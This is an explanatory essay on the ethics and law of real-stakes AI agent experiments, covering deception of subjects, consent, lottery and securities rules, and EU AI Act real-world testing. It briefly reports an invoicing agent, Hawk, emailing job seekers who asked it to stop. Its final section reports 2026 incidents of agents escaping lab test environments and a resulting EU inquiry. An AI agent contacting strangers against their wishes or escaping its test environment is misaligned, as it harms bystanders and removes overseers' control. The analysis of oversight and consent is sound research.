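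Experimental economists generally refuse to deceive their subjects, while psychologists do so more often. The economists' main reason is that if people learn that experimenters lie about money, they may stop believing what they are told about payoffs, and payment will no longer control their motives. The researcher who lied gets a result, but much of the harm falls on other researchers who recruit from the same people.

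Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008) found some evidence for this concern. They let some students believe they were playing a game with another person when their partner was a computer. They then told the students the truth and invited everyone back a few weeks later. The deceived students differed somewhat from the others in who returned and how they played.

Defenders of deception reply that some behaviour disappears when people know what a study is about. Customers who know that a shop is testing its agent's resistance to fraud may start inventing frauds. Defenders also argue that a harmless deception does little lasting damage if the researcher explains it afterwards.

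Researchers can often withhold information instead of lying. In Project Deal, for example, Anthropic did not disclose which market was real. Lying about whether a prize exists is much harder to defend. Attackers who discover the lie will have good reason to doubt the next contest, even if its prize is real.

If researchers deceive people, they should afterwards explain what was false and why, return any money people spent because of it, and let them withdraw their data, all before the logs go public. This takes planning in a crypto experiment, because the operator may know participants only by their wallet addresses and need another way to reach them.

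### People who never agreed to take part

Hawk, Bottleneck's other invoicing agent, emailed job seekers, some of whom replied "STOP" or "stop spamming me". The job seekers had published their addresses for employers, which doesn't mean they had agreed to be in an experiment.

An agent that finds its own customers can't ask each of them for consent before making contact. One solution is to recruit several hundred people who agree to receive messages from an agent and let it write only to them. They will probably be more patient than strangers, but they can report which messages they would normally have marked as spam. Another is to hold messages to anyone else in a queue and deliver only those that a person approves, which lets the researchers count the spam without sending it.

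Approved messages to strangers should state that an AI wrote them and name a person who can stop the messages. If the agent takes money by mistake, the operator should return it without waiting for a complaint.

Traders who deal with an agent on a public exchange are bystanders too, but they have chosen to trade with strangers. One $10,000 account hardly changes their risks, but thousands of agents that might buy the same token within an hour could change them a great deal. That is a good reason to run a large experiment in a closed market first.

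### American rules on research with people

The Common Rule, the main set of US rules on research with human subjects, applies to studies that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. Many universities apply similar standards to their other research, and Maryland extends the federal rules to all human-subjects research in the state. Outside Maryland, the Common Rule usually doesn't require a private company that funds its own study to seek an ethics review.

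The rule's definition of a human subject is also hard to apply to studies of agents. A human subject is a living person "about whom" a researcher obtains information, for example by interacting with them. If a university's agent emails a stranger and the researchers analyse only the agent's behaviour, it is unclear whether the stranger counts as a human subject.

Some brief and harmless behavioural studies with consenting adults are exempt from most of the requirements. The rule's examples include playing an online game and dividing "a nominal amount of received cash" with someone else. Asking people to risk $400 of their own savings seems quite different from these examples. The exemption covers deception about the nature or purpose of the research only if participants agree beforehand that they may be misled.

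When the full rules apply, a consent form can't make participants give up their legal rights, so the operator can still be liable for negligence even if participants agree to accept the risk. An ethics board can waive consent only if the risk is minimal, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and the study meets several other conditions. A study that sends people a few polite emails might qualify, but one that sends them unexpected invoices probably wouldn't.

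### Prize, chance and payment

American states generally treat a scheme as a lottery if it combines a prize, chance and payment. Private lotteries are mostly illegal, so a lawful contest usually has to leave out one of the three. Freysa had a prize and charged for entry, so whether it was a lottery would generally depend on whether it involved chance.

States disagree about how much chance makes a contest a lottery or a form of gambling. In many states, the test is whether chance matters more than skill. New York's penal law covers games whose outcome depends "in a material degree" on chance, even if skill also matters. Writing a persuasive message takes skill, but a model that varies its answers at random may accept a message it would refuse on another try. If the last sender receives a payout, the result also depends on whether other people keep sending messages.

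Free entry is the safest solution, and contests such as Gray Swan's have attracted plenty of attackers with it. Giving each participant $100 to spend on messages may not be enough, because someone who could have kept the money has arguably still paid to enter. Removing chance is harder, since even a model with no deliberate randomness can be unpredictable to its attackers. Some states also restrict contests of skill that charge for entry.

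### Managing other people's money

Nof1 traded its own money in Alpha Arena, so most rules on managing clients' money would not have applied, but they are more relevant when users supply the funds. The US Investment Advisers Act covers businesses that advise others about securities for compensation, and the Commodity Exchange Act has comparable rules for advice on futures. The rules therefore depend on the kind of asset. Shares in a technology company are securities, but staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission said in February 2025 that typical memecoins were not.

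Pooling users' money can also create a security. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946), people buy a security when they put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Separate vaults make pooling less likely, and a ban on withdrawals makes it easier to argue that the operator never held the users' money, but neither measure resolves whether the operator was managing it.

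The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation requires authorisation for businesses that manage crypto portfolios under clients' mandates "on a discretionary client-by-client basis". DX Terminal Pro resembles such a service because each user gave an agent a mandate and only the agent could choose ordinary trades. Whether the regulation applied to DXRG would depend on facts such as where it offered the service and how much control it kept. Calling the service an experiment would not by itself exempt it.

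### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development done before a system enters the market or goes into service, but it doesn't exclude testing in real-world conditions. One of the Act's explanatory recitals, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, likewise leaves the rules on such testing in force.

Article 2(6) contains a separate exemption for systems or models that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, reads it narrowly, so general-purpose models such as Claude would not qualify because developers build them for many uses. A harness written for one study might qualify, but the Act doesn't make clear whether the exemption still applies when the harness contains a general-purpose model.

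Pistillo also argues that a developer can put its own system into service by using it. On this reading, a company that lets its own agent run a café in Stockholm may have put that agent into service, even if it calls the café an experiment.

Pistillo uses the EU's chemicals law to explain what "scientific" research might mean. That law gives special treatment to research on less than a tonne of a substance a year, under controlled conditions that limit people's exposure. By analogy, a small closed market with volunteers and loss caps would have a better claim to the exemption than an agent that can email anyone. But courts don't have to accept the comparison.

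The EU AI Act has detailed rules for real-world tests of high-risk systems. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) lists the areas these systems are used in, such as biometrics, education, employment and worker management. Under Article 60, the national authority must approve the developer's testing plan, and the test can normally last at most six months. Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which would be difficult after an irreversible payment.

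Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* sets out the rule that people must freely consent before the test, after a clear explanation of its nature, its objectives and any inconvenience it may cause them.

These rules would probably cover an agent that hired and dismissed people in the EU, as Luna did in San Francisco, but probably not one that sells snacks or trades memecoins, even though it could lose far more money. The EU's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended real-world testing to high-risk systems in regulated products but did not create a set of rules for agents that handle money.

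National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the same amendment postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. Unlike the testing rules, this duty doesn't depend on whether a system is high-risk, so it matters for agents that write to customers or job applicants.

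### The dispute over escaped agents

The 2026 incidents have raised the question of whether the Act still treats an experiment as testing once an agent affects outsiders. Euronews first reported the story in October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily provided documents, but the EU's AI Office found them insufficient. It formally requested more information from both companies, including on whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

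Some lawyers say the Act does not cover the incidents because it excludes research and testing. A European Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagreed, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, for which the Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

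These duties fall on companies that develop powerful models, so they would not directly bind a small operator who rents one. But if the Commission's interpretation prevails, a developer that runs its own real-stakes experiment can't rely on the exclusion for testing once its agent escapes and affects people in the EU.
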